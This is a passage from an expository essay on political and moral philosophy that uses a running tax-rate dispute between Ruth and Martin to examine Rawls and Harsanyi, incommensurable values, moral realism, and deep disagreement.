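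The choice among policies A, B and C depends on the chooser's attitude to risk. Someone with an equal chance of being each person would choose A if they cared only about expected dollars, and C if utility rose with the logarithm of income. They would choose B if they were more cautious, so that doubling a person's income cut the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. A sufficiently cautious follower of Harsanyi will therefore agree here with Rawls, whose rule selects B because the poor person gets $30,000, compared with $20,000 under A and $25,000 under C.

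Harsanyi thought that Rawls's rule was absurdly cautious. He imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. A person who looked only at the worst outcome would have to stay in New York, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Rawls replied that he had never meant the rule for everyday choices, where people know that the risk is tiny. That answers the example, but whether the rule applies to choosing a tax system then depends on whether that choice is more like the choice between jobs or more like a gamble that could end in slavery. In a country with secure liberties and a basic welfare system, a five-point change in the top tax rate looks more like the choice between jobs.

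Harsanyi's average also requires comparisons between one person's well-being and another's, which Robbins thought no evidence could support. Robbins wrote that if members of some caste claimed to get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as everyone else, we could be indignant but could not refute them. Putnam replies that we don't need to be able to compare every pair of people, and that it is not absurd to think $1,000 means almost nothing to Bill Gates and a great deal to someone about to lose their home. This seems right, since someone who doubted even that should also doubt that one stranger's broken leg hurts more than another's mosquito bite. But rough comparisons like these aren't enough to decide between B and C.

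Martin has a different objection. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people who don't know what anyone has done can't choose principles that depend on what people have done. The veil hides who performed the operations and who inherited a fortune, so the people behind it can't apply Martin's standard. Ruth could answer that they might still let everyone keep their earnings, if they expected to do well under that rule. But then they would be choosing the rule for its results, and Martin thinks people have a right to what they earn whatever the results.

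He can also point out that he is already impartial, since he would let everyone keep what they have earned, including people he dislikes and people who earn far more than he does. Impartiality rules out favouring oneself, but it doesn't settle whether Ruth and Martin should be impartial about people's well-being or about their entitlements.

### What groups chose in the laboratory

From the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested what people would choose in something like these conditions. With colleagues in several places, they brought students together in groups of five to study four principles for distributing income:

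- make the lowest income as high as possible, which is close to Rawls's view
- make the average income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible, provided nobody falls below a set floor
- make the average as high as possible, provided the gap between top and bottom stays within a set limit

The students discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then randomly assigned each student to an income class and paid them according to the principle their group had chosen.

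In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer reported that about 78 percent of the 81 groups chose the highest average income with a floor. About 12 percent chose the highest average with no conditions, and only one group chose to make the lowest income as high as possible. Groups in Poland made much the same choice as groups in North America.

The agreement is impressive but covers less than it seems to, because a group that wanted a floor also had to decide how high to set it. With a floor of $15,000, the principle selects policy A, which has the highest average income. A floor of $22,000 rules out A and selects C. A floor of $28,000 leaves only B. Everyone could accept the principle and still disagree as widely as Ruth and Martin do about how much to give up for the poor.

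The results are also weak evidence against either Rawls or Harsanyi. The students risked only a few dollars, while Rawls was reasoning about people who might lose their freedom or their livelihood. Harsanyi's chooser wants the highest average utility, not the highest average income, so a cautious chooser might well insist on an income floor. The students had also grown up with ideas about fairness that no experimenter could hide from them.

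In a later version, students earned their money by correcting spelling mistakes, and the better-paid ones gave up some of it to support the others. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that support for the floor largely held up. Working for their earnings evidently didn't make these students think of them as untouchable. But those who chose the rule with their group agreed to it before they started work, and Martin can say that nobody ever asked for his agreement.

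## Whether tradeoffs between different values have exact answers

Ruth gives the families' dollars a weight of 1.5. She probably couldn't explain why she chose 1.5 rather than 1.4 or 1.6, and more facts about taxes and families might not help her. So even a person with all the facts and nobody to disagree with may have no exact answer about how much of one good thing to give up for another.

Suppose Ruth is advising a government that is choosing between two budgets of the same size. The hospital budget would pay for 5,000 extra operations and a year of tutoring for 5,000 pupils. The school budget would pay for 2,000 extra operations and a year of tutoring for 14,000 pupils. Ruth is sure of these figures. She thinks hard about what the operations would do for patients and what the tutoring would do for children, and concludes that neither budget is better.

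It is tempting to infer that the budgets are equally good. Philosophers test this inference by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose the hospitals find a way to do ten more operations for the same money. Ruth can then reason as follows:

1. Neither of the original budgets is better than the other.
2. The hospital budget with ten more operations is better than the original hospital budget.
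3. The improved hospital budget is still not better than the school budget, because ten operations are too few to decide between plans that differ by thousands of patients and pupils.
4. If the original budgets were equally good, any improvement to one would make it better than the other, as a grain of rice tips a perfectly balanced scale.
5. So the original budgets are not equally good.

This is the small-improvement argument, versions of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces to the 1950s. In the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's version, a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Philosophers often call such options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, though some use the word more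 narrowly.

### A range of weights

Sen has long argued that people can choose sensibly with a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked, which economists call a partial ordering. One way to build such a ranking is to replace Ruth's single weight with a range. Suppose she thinks an operation is worth as much as tutoring between two and four pupils, and can't narrow it down further. She ranks one budget above another only if it scores higher at every weight from 2 to 4.

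The table adds two more budgets. One splits the money between hospitals and schools, with a little lost to extra administration, and the other spreads it over many small schemes. The last three columns give each budget's total value, measured in pupils tutored.

| Budget | Operations | Pupils tutored | Value at weight 2 | Value at weight 3 | Value at weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 5,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
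| School | 2,000 | 14,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 | 22,000 |
| Split | 3,500 | 9,300 | 16,300 | 19,800 | 23,300 |
| Scattered | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 18,000 |

Ruth can't rank the budgets because the school budget is ahead at a weight of 2 and the hospital budget is ahead at a weight of 4. Ten more operations wouldn't change this, because at a weight of 2 the hospital budget is 3,000 behind and they would add only 20 to its value. It would need more than 1,500 extra operations to come out ahead across her whole range of weights. Her judgements about the small improvement are therefore consistent, but they would not be at any single weight. At exactly 3 the budgets tie, so ten more operations would put the hospital budget ahead, and at any other weight one budget is already better.

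Ruth can still reject the scattered budget, which is worse than both the hospital and school budgets at every weight from 2 to 4. It funds tutoring for more pupils than the hospital budget does, and more operations than the school budget does. But she would prefer it to the hospital budget only if she thought an operation was worth less than tutoring half a pupil, and to the school budget only if she thought an operation was worth more than tutoring eight. The same method works for two people. If Martin's range ran from 5 to 7, he would rank the hospital budget above the school budget and Ruth would not, but both would reject the scattered one.

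Economists have usually said that a rational person picks an option at least as good as every other. No budget in the table passes that test. Sen proposed a weaker test, which permits any option as long as no available option is better. Under the first test, Ruth couldn't rationally choose any budget. She would be like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which was better, even though starving was clearly worse than eating either.

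Sen's rule permits the split budget as well as the hospital and school budgets. That seems too generous, because the split is never the best choice, whatever an operation is worth. The school budget beats it at weights below 3, the hospital budget beats it at weights above 3, and both beat it at exactly 3. In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz describe a stricter rule from the British philosopher John Broome, which would exclude the split. It permits an option only if, on at least one acceptable way of making "better" precise, that option is at least as good as all the others. Broome's rule seems better here, unless Ruth has a reason for splitting the money that the table leaves out, such as fairness between patients and pupils.

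### An exact answer that nobody can find

Sen also distinguished between a ranking that has gaps because someone hasn't finished thinking and one whose gaps would remain after any amount of thought. Ruth needs to know which kind she has before deciding whether to keep arguing.

Perhaps an exact weight exists and she doesn't know it. If it is 3.2, the hospital budget is better, and choosing the other would be a mistake. More argument might then help her, as might advice from people who understand illness or education better than she does.

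*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) argues that ignorance can't explain every case. Someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea may find that neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. The drinker is the authority on how the drinks taste to them, so it is hard to see what they could be ignorant of.

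Ruth has no such authority over which budget is better for the country. For cases like hers, Chang describes a committee choosing between two philosophers for a job. The members read all of both candidates' work, discuss it at length, consult experts around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks this gives them positive evidence that neither is better, not just a lack of evidence that one is. The example is less convincing than the coffee and tea example, because a careful committee can still miss something.

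But if an exact weight exists, as the ignorance view holds, and the hospitals add operations to their budget one at a time, one particular operation will change the hospital budget from worse than the school budget to at least as good. It is hard to imagine why it would be that operation and not the one before.

### No comparison, or a fourth kind

Raz concluded that the options in such cases cannot be compared. Ruth has good reasons for each budget, so she would be justified in choosing either. Further argument could correct her facts or show her a budget better than both, but it could not show that one of these two is better than the other.

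Raz thought that some refusals to compare are part of what people value. In his example, a person is indignant when offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought that people willing to put a price on companionship can't fully have it. He did not infer that companionship is worth more than money, since people who give up companionship for money would then be acting against reason. His view may explain some of the anger at officials who trade lives against money. It doesn't help Ruth much, because a government that refuses to compare patients with pupils still has to pass a budget.

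Chang thinks Raz was too quick to conclude that the two budgets can't be compared. Suppose we cut operations from the hospital budget one at a time until hardly any are left. The result is clearly worse than the school budget, so the two can be compared. Chang finds it implausible that adding back a single operation could make them impossible to compare. If no single operation can, the original budgets can be compared too. Since neither is better and they are not equal, they must stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par".

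Several philosophers have questioned this argument, and Ruth's range of weights shows one way it could fail. The school budget is better at every weight until the hospital budget reaches 4,250 operations, where the two tie at a weight of 4. With one more operation, Ruth can no longer rank them. Chang could fairly reply that nobody's range has such exact ends, but then the point where the comparison stops may be vague.

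If the budgets are on a par, it is a mistake to argue about which is better, because neither is. Chang thinks a person can then create a new reason to choose one option by committing to it. Someone who commits to interior design over banking, for example, may afterwards have more reason to stay in it. This is plausible for a career, but a government that commits to hospitals does so on behalf of people who might have committed to schools.

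### Whether "better" is vague

Broome thinks the missing answer comes from vagueness. In his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's book, he compares a reddish orange with colours ranging from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange and bluish purple definitely isn't, but for some colours in between, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that they are redder. Looking more closely won't help, because the word "redder" isn't precise enough.

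If "better" is vague in the same way, each weight from 2 to 4 is an acceptable way of making it precise. People who agree on that range but still argue about which of the two budgets is better are like people arguing about a borderline colour, who can settle the question only by choosing where to draw the line.

In another chapter of the book, Chang objects that drawing a line doesn't settle hard choices. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, people can decide to call him bald, and no question remains. But if Ruth decides to call the hospital budget better, she will still wonder whether it is. Chang says this is true even when little is at stake, as when a teacher declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's. However, someone convinced that "better" is vague might stop wondering, just as people don't count hairs to find out exactly where baldness begins.

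Broome once made a more ambitious argument that vagueness rules out Raz's and Chang's explanations. It relied on the principle that if one option is definitely not better than another, and it is unclear whether the other is better, then the other is definitely better. The philosopher Luke Elson found a counterexample in his own holiday plans. He prefers large countries to countries that aren't large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and it is unclear whether France is better than Ireland. Broome's principle implies that France is definitely better, but that would be true only if France were definitely large, which it isn't. Broome has given up the principle. He and Elson both still think vagueness is the right explanation, and Elson defends it without the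 principle in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

Broome's newer argument is about people who change their minds. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student in occupied France who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. Suppose the student turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain and the next day accepts a more dangerous one. Each choice seems permissible by itself, yet he ends up with a worse option than the one he turned down.

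A government could do the same. Suppose it chooses the school budget over the hospital budget, and a month later switches to a hospital budget with 100 fewer operations. The first decision was wrong if an operation is worth more than tutoring three pupils, and the switch was wrong if it is worth that much or less. So the government made a mistake at every weight in the range, even if no fact determines which decision was the mistake. Broome thinks the vagueness view has the advantage of explaining this.

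Chang draws the opposite conclusion. On Chang's view, people need to be able to change direction in life, even if they lose something by it, and they may do so when they face hard choices. That seems reasonable for the student but is harder to accept for a ministry that learned nothing new during the month and left 100 patients without operations.

### Conflicting values

The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known argument that political choices lack a single ideal solution. Berlin (1969) says in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that when people agree on ends, the only questions left are technical ones about means. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he argues that the ends themselves conflict. For example, a government may have to restrict some people's liberty to feed the hungry and shelter the homeless. Berlin thought that no society could fully have every good thing, even in principle,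 because some great goods exclude one another. "We are doomed to choose", he wrote, and any choice may bring an irreparable loss.

Berlin is right that conflicts like these are unavoidable, but a choice that involves an unavoidable loss can still have an exact answer. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that losing something irreplaceable is different from being unable to compare the options. Someone who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate. Similarly, if an operation were worth exactly as much as tutoring 3.2 pupils, the hospital budget would be better, but the pupils who went without tutoring would still have lost something.

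The problem can arise even with a single value. A hospital manager who cares only about health must still compare longer lives with less painful ones, and may be unable to say exactly how many months of life a given amount of pain relief is worth.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin spent much of his career arguing against the claim that hard questions have no right answer. He began with the law, where his critics held that judges often have to use their own discretion in hard cases because neither side is legally right. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin argues that neither the vagueness of legal terms nor disagreement among lawyers supports this view.

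Dworkin later made a similar argument about morality. If Ruth sees good arguments for both budgets and can't tell which are stronger, that is reason enough for her to say she is uncertain. But if she says there is no right answer, she is claiming that nobody could have a good enough reason to prefer either budget, and she has to argue for that as she would for any other claim about the budgets. If someone said that values are plural and nobody can realise them all, Dworkin would reply that this is obvious and leaves open which choice is best.

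The distinction can affect what people should do. Dworkin mentions the Catholic Church's argument that people who are unsure whether a fetus is a person should oppose abortion, in case it is. The argument has no force for someone who thinks the question has no right answer. Similarly, if Ruth is uncertain which budget is better, she has a reason to postpone the decision and think further. If she is sure that neither is better, postponing it would only make patients and pupils wait.

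Dworkin thought some questions have no right answer. For example, he thought that neither Picasso nor Beethoven was the greater genius, and that they were not exactly equal either. He argued that artists respond to their own traditions, so only rough comparisons make sense across different arts. He admitted that this might not convince everyone, but it is a reason about art, the kind of reason he asked others to give.

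The small-improvement argument gives Ruth part of what Dworkin demands, but only if she judges that ten more operations would leave the hospital budget no better than the school budget. If she merely can't tell which of the original budgets is better, she should be equally unsure whether the improved hospital budget is better than the school budget, and then she can't make the judgment the argument needs. Many people who say such questions have no right answer probably haven't checked whether they have made that judgment or are only unsure.

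Even when a question has no right answer, people may still have something to argue about. Dworkin imagined that Congress had ordered a statue of either Picasso or Beethoven, whichever was the greater artist. If the officials in charge concluded that neither was greater, they would still have to consider what else might favour one statue, such as which would do more to encourage interest in the arts. A government that can't rank two budgets can likewise ask which one it promised to voters, or which would be easier to reverse.

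### Wrong answers without an exact right one

Officials could abuse the idea that a tradeoff has no exact answer. *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* points out that the more incommensurability decision makers accept, the more options are initially justified, though other norms, such as a ban on sex discrimination, still exclude some. Suppose the split budget were not on offer and Ruth's range ran from 0.4 to 9 instead of 2 to 4. She could no longer rank the scattered budget below either the hospital or the school budget, so Sen's rule would permit the scattered budget. People who agree that no exact weight exists therefore still have good reason to argue about the range, and someone who thinks an operation is worth less than half a pupil's tutoring should have to explain why.

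Ruth can also support the tax rise without an exact weight. Suppose she can say only that a dollar is worth between 1.4 and 1.6 times as much in the families' hands as in a high earner's. With an elasticity of 0.25, the earlier formula then gives a best top rate between 43 and 50 percent. Even if moral realists are right that there are moral facts, there may be no fact about which rate in that range is best for her. But 45 percent is better than 40 at every weight she accepts, and 20 percent is far too low. If Martin's weight is between 1.05 and 1.15, his best rate is between 11 and 26 percent. The two ranges don't overlap, so their disagreement can't come from the lack of an exact answer.

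## Whether disagreements about basic values have correct answers

Suppose Ruth and Martin have cleared up everything they can. They agree that 80 cents of each dollar will reach families, they use "better" in the same way, and each holds consistent views. Martin has given up his claim about a right to earnings and now judges policies, as Ruth does, by how well people's lives go. They also agree on how much good an extra dollar does in each household. But Ruth thinks an improvement counts for much more when it goes to someone badly off, and Martin thinks only a little more. Her weight is still 1.5 and his is still 1.1, so they vote differently.

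Philosophers disagree about whether either of them has made a mistake.

### Three accounts of one disagreement

Moral realists hold that the right weight doesn't depend on what Ruth and Martin think, so at most one of them is right. Whoever is wrong may have made no mistake in reasoning, just as an astronomer can calculate correctly from a bad measurement and get a planet's mass wrong.

Realists can hold that some moral questions have correct answers and others don't. Tersman notes that some realists attribute certain disputes to vagueness or incommensurable values. But people who had thought hard about a question with no answer would probably notice this and stop holding confident opinions about it, whereas Ruth and Martin have thought hard and are both confident.

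Expressivists think that the weight Ruth assigns expresses an attitude or a plan, so she and Martin have what Stevenson called a disagreement in attitude. Modern expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard think that one of them can still be mistaken, even though an attitude isn't a description that could turn out false. They think saying "it is true that the government ought to raise the tax" adds little or nothing to saying that the government ought to raise it. Ruth says it ought to, so she can also say that this is true and that Martin is mistaken. On this view, she takes a side when she says so, as does anyone else who judges the matter. Björnsson adds that people may have a practical reason to hold everyone's moral judgements to the same standard, because doing so helps them coordinate their attitudes.

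Expressivists can also explain what it is to give a reason. On their view, when Ruth says that hungry children are a reason to raise the tax, she is favouring a policy of letting facts about hunger guide what the government does. Martin can ask whether she follows that policy elsewhere, and she may change her mind if she finds that she doesn't.

They have a harder time explaining how Ruth could doubt herself. Blackburn answers, roughly, that when she wonders whether her weight of 1.5 is wrong, she is wondering whether she would change it if she became better informed, more sympathetic or more consistent. The philosopher Andy Egan objected in 2007 that this makes her oddly privileged. If she would keep her weight through every change she counts as an improvement, she can't coherently wonder whether it is wrong anyway, yet she can call Martin's weight wrong even if he would keep it through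 all his own improvements. Blackburn can reply that Ruth never knows whether she would keep her weight, so she always has room for doubt. That seems enough to support modesty, although a realist can say more simply that even her best efforts might miss the truth.

Relativists think that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, so their verdict on a disagreement depends on whose standard counts. If a society's standard counts, Ruth and Martin may well share one, and either could be mistaken about what it implies. If each person's own standard counts, both can be right. But then Ruth is saying only that the tax fits her standard, and Martin that it doesn't fit his, so they haven't contradicted each other. Critics of relativism have long found this implausible. Tersman reports that some relativists answer by borrowing the expressivists' idea that the two disagree in attitude.

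Others defend the possibility of faultless disagreement, in which two people disagree about a single claim and neither is at fault. On this view, Ruth and Martin are making incompatible claims about the tax, because nobody who applies a single standard can call both true. But whether each claim is true depends on the standard of the person assessing it, so Ruth's claim is true and Martin's is false by her standard, and the reverse holds by his.

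If Ruth is entitled to call Martin's claim false, it is hard to see what makes him faultless. She can say that he followed his own standard correctly, but a realist could say the same of someone who reasons carefully from a false premise. The relativist has to add that Martin had no other standard to meet, which the realist denies.

Realists often argue that people talk about morality as though it had a single set of right answers. Björnsson, however, cites studies in which people often denied that at least one side of a moral disagreement must be wrong. In one, published by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues in 2011, people were more willing to say that both sides could be right when the two came from very different cultures than when they shared one, as Ruth and Martin do. These studies measure what people believe about moral claims, and those beliefs could be wrong.

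### The argument from persistent disagreement

Moral disagreements often outlast any amount of discussion, and some philosophers take this as evidence against realism. Their argument needs three premises:

1. If a moral question has a correct answer, people can discover it in favourable conditions.
2. If people can discover it in favourable conditions, people in those conditions will come to agree on it.
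3. Some moral disagreements would persist even in favourable conditions.

Together these imply that some disputed moral questions have no correct answer.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave a well-known version in 1977. He thought that people's ways of life explain the differences between moral codes better than the idea that most people perceive objective values badly. People approve of monogamy, he suggested, because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. Tersman points out that this explanation is compatible with the existence of moral facts. People could approve of monogamy out of habit and also be right about it. Mackie's explanation at most removes a reason for believing in moral facts, so anyone who wants to refute realism needs something like the first premise.

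A realist could reject that premise and say that moral facts exist but nobody can discover them. Few realists want to, because it would leave them with what the realist Russ Shafer-Landau calls "a logically coherent position that contains about zero appeal". They could more comfortably say that people can discover some moral facts but not all. The right weight for the families' dollars might then be among the facts nobody can discover, which wouldn't help Ruth convince Martin.

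Most realists dispute the third premise instead. They argue that people who disagree about morality are hardly ever in favourable conditions, even when they appear to be.

Some philosophers suggest that the parties disagree about facts without noticing. The American philosopher Richard Boyd even claimed that "agreement on nonmoral issues would eliminate almost all disagreement" about ordinary moral questions. This is hard to believe about taxes, since in a 1996 survey economists' values predicted their policy views much better than their factual estimates did.

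Self-interest may also cause these disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* gives the example of disputes over the distribution of wealth, in which people may be defending their class interests without quite realising it. This could explain why a surgeon who pays the top tax rate gives little weight to the interests of the poor, but not why another surgeon votes to raise her own taxes.

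The philosopher David Brink stresses that most people have never reflected systematically on their moral views, so we don't know what they would think if they tried to reach reflective equilibrium. Professional philosophers have tried, but egalitarians and libertarians among them still disagree about what justice requires. Brink could say that they haven't reflected well enough. Tersman warns, however, that philosophers describe the method so vaguely that it may be hard to tell whether anyone has applied it competently.

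Parfit thought secular ethics was too young for philosophers' disagreements to prove much, and compared it with the natural sciences before the scientific revolution. Religion had held back both, so he thought it reasonable to hope for more agreement later. This is a fair warning against giving up too soon. But the hope is reasonable only if something is leading philosophers towards the same answers, and the youth of the subject doesn't show that anything is.

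Realists have some evidence of progress, because people once argued fiercely over slavery and now almost everyone condemns it. A follower of Mackie might say this change also reflects a change in how people live. That explanation seems incomplete, since many abolitionists condemned slavery while their own societies still profited from it. But agreement that slavery is wrong gives little reason to expect agreement on whether a weight in a tradeoff should be 1.1 or 1.5.

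### Insults in the American South

John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich looked for a real disagreement that realists couldn't explain away. They used research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen (1996) on white men in the American South, who are more likely than white men elsewhere in the country to be involved in killings that start with an argument. Nisbett and Cohen attributed this to a "culture of honor" that permits violence in response to an insult. They traced this culture to settlers from herding regions of Britain, where a man who seemed ready to fight was less likely to have his animals stolen.

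In one study, researchers posing as a 27-year-old looking for work wrote to hundreds of employers around the country. In some letters, the applicant admitted that he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to fight. In others, he admitted to stealing a vehicle when his family needed money. Of the 112 replies the researchers assessed, those from southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than those from northern ones. Southern and northern employers did not differ in how they treated the thief.

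In another study, at the University of Michigan, a man working for the researchers bumped into white male students in a corridor and insulted them. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose about twice as much in southerners who were insulted as in southerners who were not. The insult made no such difference to northerners.

Doris and his colleagues argued that better information or clearer thinking probably wouldn't remove this disagreement. Northerners and southerners agree that the man in the bar insulted the applicant. The employers sympathised with a stranger from Michigan, so southerners are not making an exception for themselves, and there is no sign that they reason worse than northerners. The two groups also share a country and a language, so if they would still disagree, people with less in common probably would too.

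The evidence is suggestive but doesn't establish that the disagreement would last. Nobody asked the employers to reflect on their views, so Brink's reply still applies. If they had considered how many deaths the honour code causes, they might have judged the killer more harshly, or said that honour was worth those deaths. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser objected in 2010 that the two regions differ only in how strongly they disapprove of such violence, which they didn't consider a real moral disagreement. This objection seems weak, because people who disapprove to different degrees can disagree about what to do, as Ruth and Martin do. The hormone study is less relevant than it looks, since a man can be furious at an insult and still think it wrong to hit anyone.

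*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) disputes Nisbett and Cohen's theory that honour norms arose to deter attackers. But the philosophical argument depends only on the difference in attitudes, whatever its origin.

Fraser and Hauser preferred an example from Chiapas in Mexico. Most people in Western countries think it worse to cause a harm by acting than to let the same harm happen, and so do Maya who live in towns. Linda Abarbanell and Hauser found in 2010 that rural Maya in the same region do not. The distinction between causing and allowing harm matters for taxation, because someone might think it worse for a government to take money from a surgeon than to leave a child poor. The study doesn't show whether rural and urban Maya would still differ after hearing each other's reasons.

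### Whether fully rational people would agree

Realists can also try to show that ideal reasoners would agree, even if actual people don't. The Australian philosopher Michael Smith attempted this in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, Ruth has a reason to support the tax if a fully rational version of her would want her to support it. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, all the relevant true ones, and desires that are as coherent and unified as possible. Smith also thought that a reason for one person must be a reason for anyone in the same circumstances. So moral reasons of this kind exist only if fully rational people would all end up wanting the same things, and he believed that they would.

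If Smith is right, two of the senses of "settled" are linked, because a moral question has a correct answer only when ideal reasoners would agree on it.

But Ruth and Martin already have coherent desires and all the relevant facts. Coherence requires Martin to treat similar cases alike, and he does so with a weight of 1.1. Björnsson reports that few philosophers think the rules of rationality are rich enough to determine what we are trying to get right in moral judgements. Smith needs a rule that excludes 1.1 or 1.5 without assuming how much the poor should count. "Show equal concern for everyone" excludes neither, since both Ruth and Martin can claim to follow it. Smith could say that anyone with the wrong weight is not fully rational, but that would make it true by definition that rational people would agree, and it wouldn't help us find the right weight.

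Nobody has shown that such a rule is impossible, so Smith's claim may still be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology*, some realists deny that moral truth requires people to converge, so their position doesn't depend on Smith's claim. On their view, Ruth could be right about 1.5 even if no argument would persuade a rational opponent.

### Disagreements too deep for argument

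Fogelin (2005), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, argued that some disagreements lack the shared background that argument needs. In his first example, a man says he is taking a certain road because he wants to pick up the fish last. This works as a reason because his companion knows the local shops and also prefers fresh fish. She can reply that they should buy the ice cream last because it will melt. They share so many beliefs and preferences that they hardly need to mention them. People who argue normally also share ways of settling disputes, such as looking up a baseball player's record.

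Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between principles that people usually leave unstated. His example is racial quotas. Opponents complain that quotas benefit individuals who never suffered discrimination and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters reply that one group wronged another and owes it compensation. Both sides may accept the same history and statistics, but opponents assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups can have them too. Such principles belong to whole systems of belief and ways of living, so stating them doesn't help much. Fogelin concluded that no rational procedure can resolve these disagreements and that only persuasion is left. In a note, he added that different scales of preference can also produce deep disagreements, which might cover Ruth's and Martin's weights.

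His argument assumes that people must share a background before they can argue. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal logic*, replied that shared beliefs are often a result of argument. People who start far apart can expose weaknesses in each other's views, discover problems in their own, and work out a position that both can accept for a time. He pointed out that both sides in the debate over quotas already share a great deal and have argued at a high level.

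Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, asked how Ruth could expose a weakness in Martin's view except by appealing to something he already accepts. Otherwise she has to present a new claim and hope he accepts it without an argument, as someone accepts that it is raining when a friend opens the blind. Davson-Galle counted such acceptance as non-rational, but opening a blind is a good way to correct a belief. Larry Wright therefore separates Fogelin's modest claim, that argument can't resolve some disputes, from his more radical claim that nothing rational can. If Martin gives the poor more weight after spending a week with a poor family, he may be responding to something real about their lives, or he may just have grown fond of them.

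Davson-Galle also thought that two people could be stuck over a single claim even if their whole systems of belief didn't clash. Ruth and Martin are an example. They share nearly everything Fogelin says an argument requires, but they can't determine from any of it how much extra weight to give an improvement for someone badly off.

In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, Feldman argued against Fogelin's other premise, that people can't rationally assess background principles. He argued that the evidence must support a principle, count against it, or do neither. If it does neither, both sides should suspend judgement. Suppose two people disagree about who won the 1955 World Series, and two equally good encyclopedias give different answers. Neither person should go on believing whichever one they read first. If both suspend judgement, they no longer disagree, though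 they still don't know who won.

The same may apply to Ruth if Martin is as well informed and careful as she is. Tersman describes an argument by the philosopher Sarah McGrath that a person doesn't know something if someone else denies it and she has no more reason to think that the other person is wrong than that she is. By this test, Ruth doesn't know that the weight should be 1.5, even if it should. Other philosophers think that she may keep her view if her reasons are good enough. McGrath's argument doesn't apply to Ruth and Martin's shared view that a dollar should count for more in the families' hands.

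Suspending judgement, as Feldman proposes, doesn't help Ruth and Martin much, because they still have to vote. If they both abstain, the rate stays at 40 percent, as Martin wanted. Feldman acknowledges that governments have to adopt policies whatever people ought to believe. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, objects that Feldman has shown only how two people might reach the same attitude, when Fogelin was asking how they could find substantial common ground. In other cases, suspending judgement looks like the wrong result. Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, gives the example of a scientist and a creationist arguing about the age of the Earth, where the scientist shouldn't suspend judgement just because the creationist won't give way.

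Melchior proposes that philosophers stop using the term "deep disagreement". Fogelin invented it, so they can't discover its true meaning by consulting their intuitions, and they now use it for several different things. Fogelin's own examples don't fit his definition well, since people who argue about quotas share many moral principles. Melchior would rather study each kind of disagreement separately and ask which kinds can't be resolved rationally.

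Arroyo, in *Folk and Theoretical Concepts of Deep Disagreements*, argues that the idea of deep disagreement was in use before Fogelin wrote about it in 1985. A search of earlier books and newspapers found more than 6,500 uses of the phrase. People typically apply it to heated, persistent disputes about fundamental matters that divide large groups. Arroyo thinks different philosophical theories may each explain part of this pattern. But a dispute can be heated and persistent just because both sides are stubborn, so the popular meaning doesn't identify the disputes that argument can't resolve.

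Popa (2022), in *On the rational resolution of (deep) disagreements*, argues that no special class of principles is beyond argument. The creationist's rule that scripture is the best guide to the Earth's age has the same form as a rule that only people from Naples can judge Neapolitan pizza dough, and people can ask for reasons for either. Popa thinks people resolve disagreements by observing facts together, or by arguing until they reach a question that such facts can answer. This may work for the age of the Earth, but it doesn't help Ruth and Martin, because they already agree on the facts.

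Melchior seems right that the label matters less than what the two sides lack. Fogelin's pessimism may be justified for Ruth and Martin as described here. But that is because the example assumes that they have no relevant facts or inconsistencies left to find, which real people can seldom be sure of.

### Being right and being entitled to decide

Ruth may not be entitled to impose the tax on Martin even if the realists are right, the correct weight is 1.5, and she has good reasons for believing that it is. Estlund has argued that being right about a decision does not by itself give a person authority to make it. A passenger who knows a better route may suggest it to the driver but may not take the wheel.

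John Rawls explained in *Political Liberalism* (1993) why reasonable people in a free society can be expected to keep disagreeing. Evidence is complicated and points in different directions. People who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently, and their experience of life affects the weight they give each one. Many concepts are vague, and no society can make room for every value. Rawls called these the burdens of judgement. They would exist even if every question had a correct answer, so Martin could be mistaken about the weight without being selfish, stupid or unreasonable.

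Rawls inferred that reasonable people will not use state power to force their own religion or philosophy of life on others. He thought a government should exercise power under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably accept. This requirement leaves many questions to ordinary politics. Rawls said that much tax legislation does not raise constitutional questions, so he could allow Ruth and Martin to vote on the top tax rate according to their own weights.

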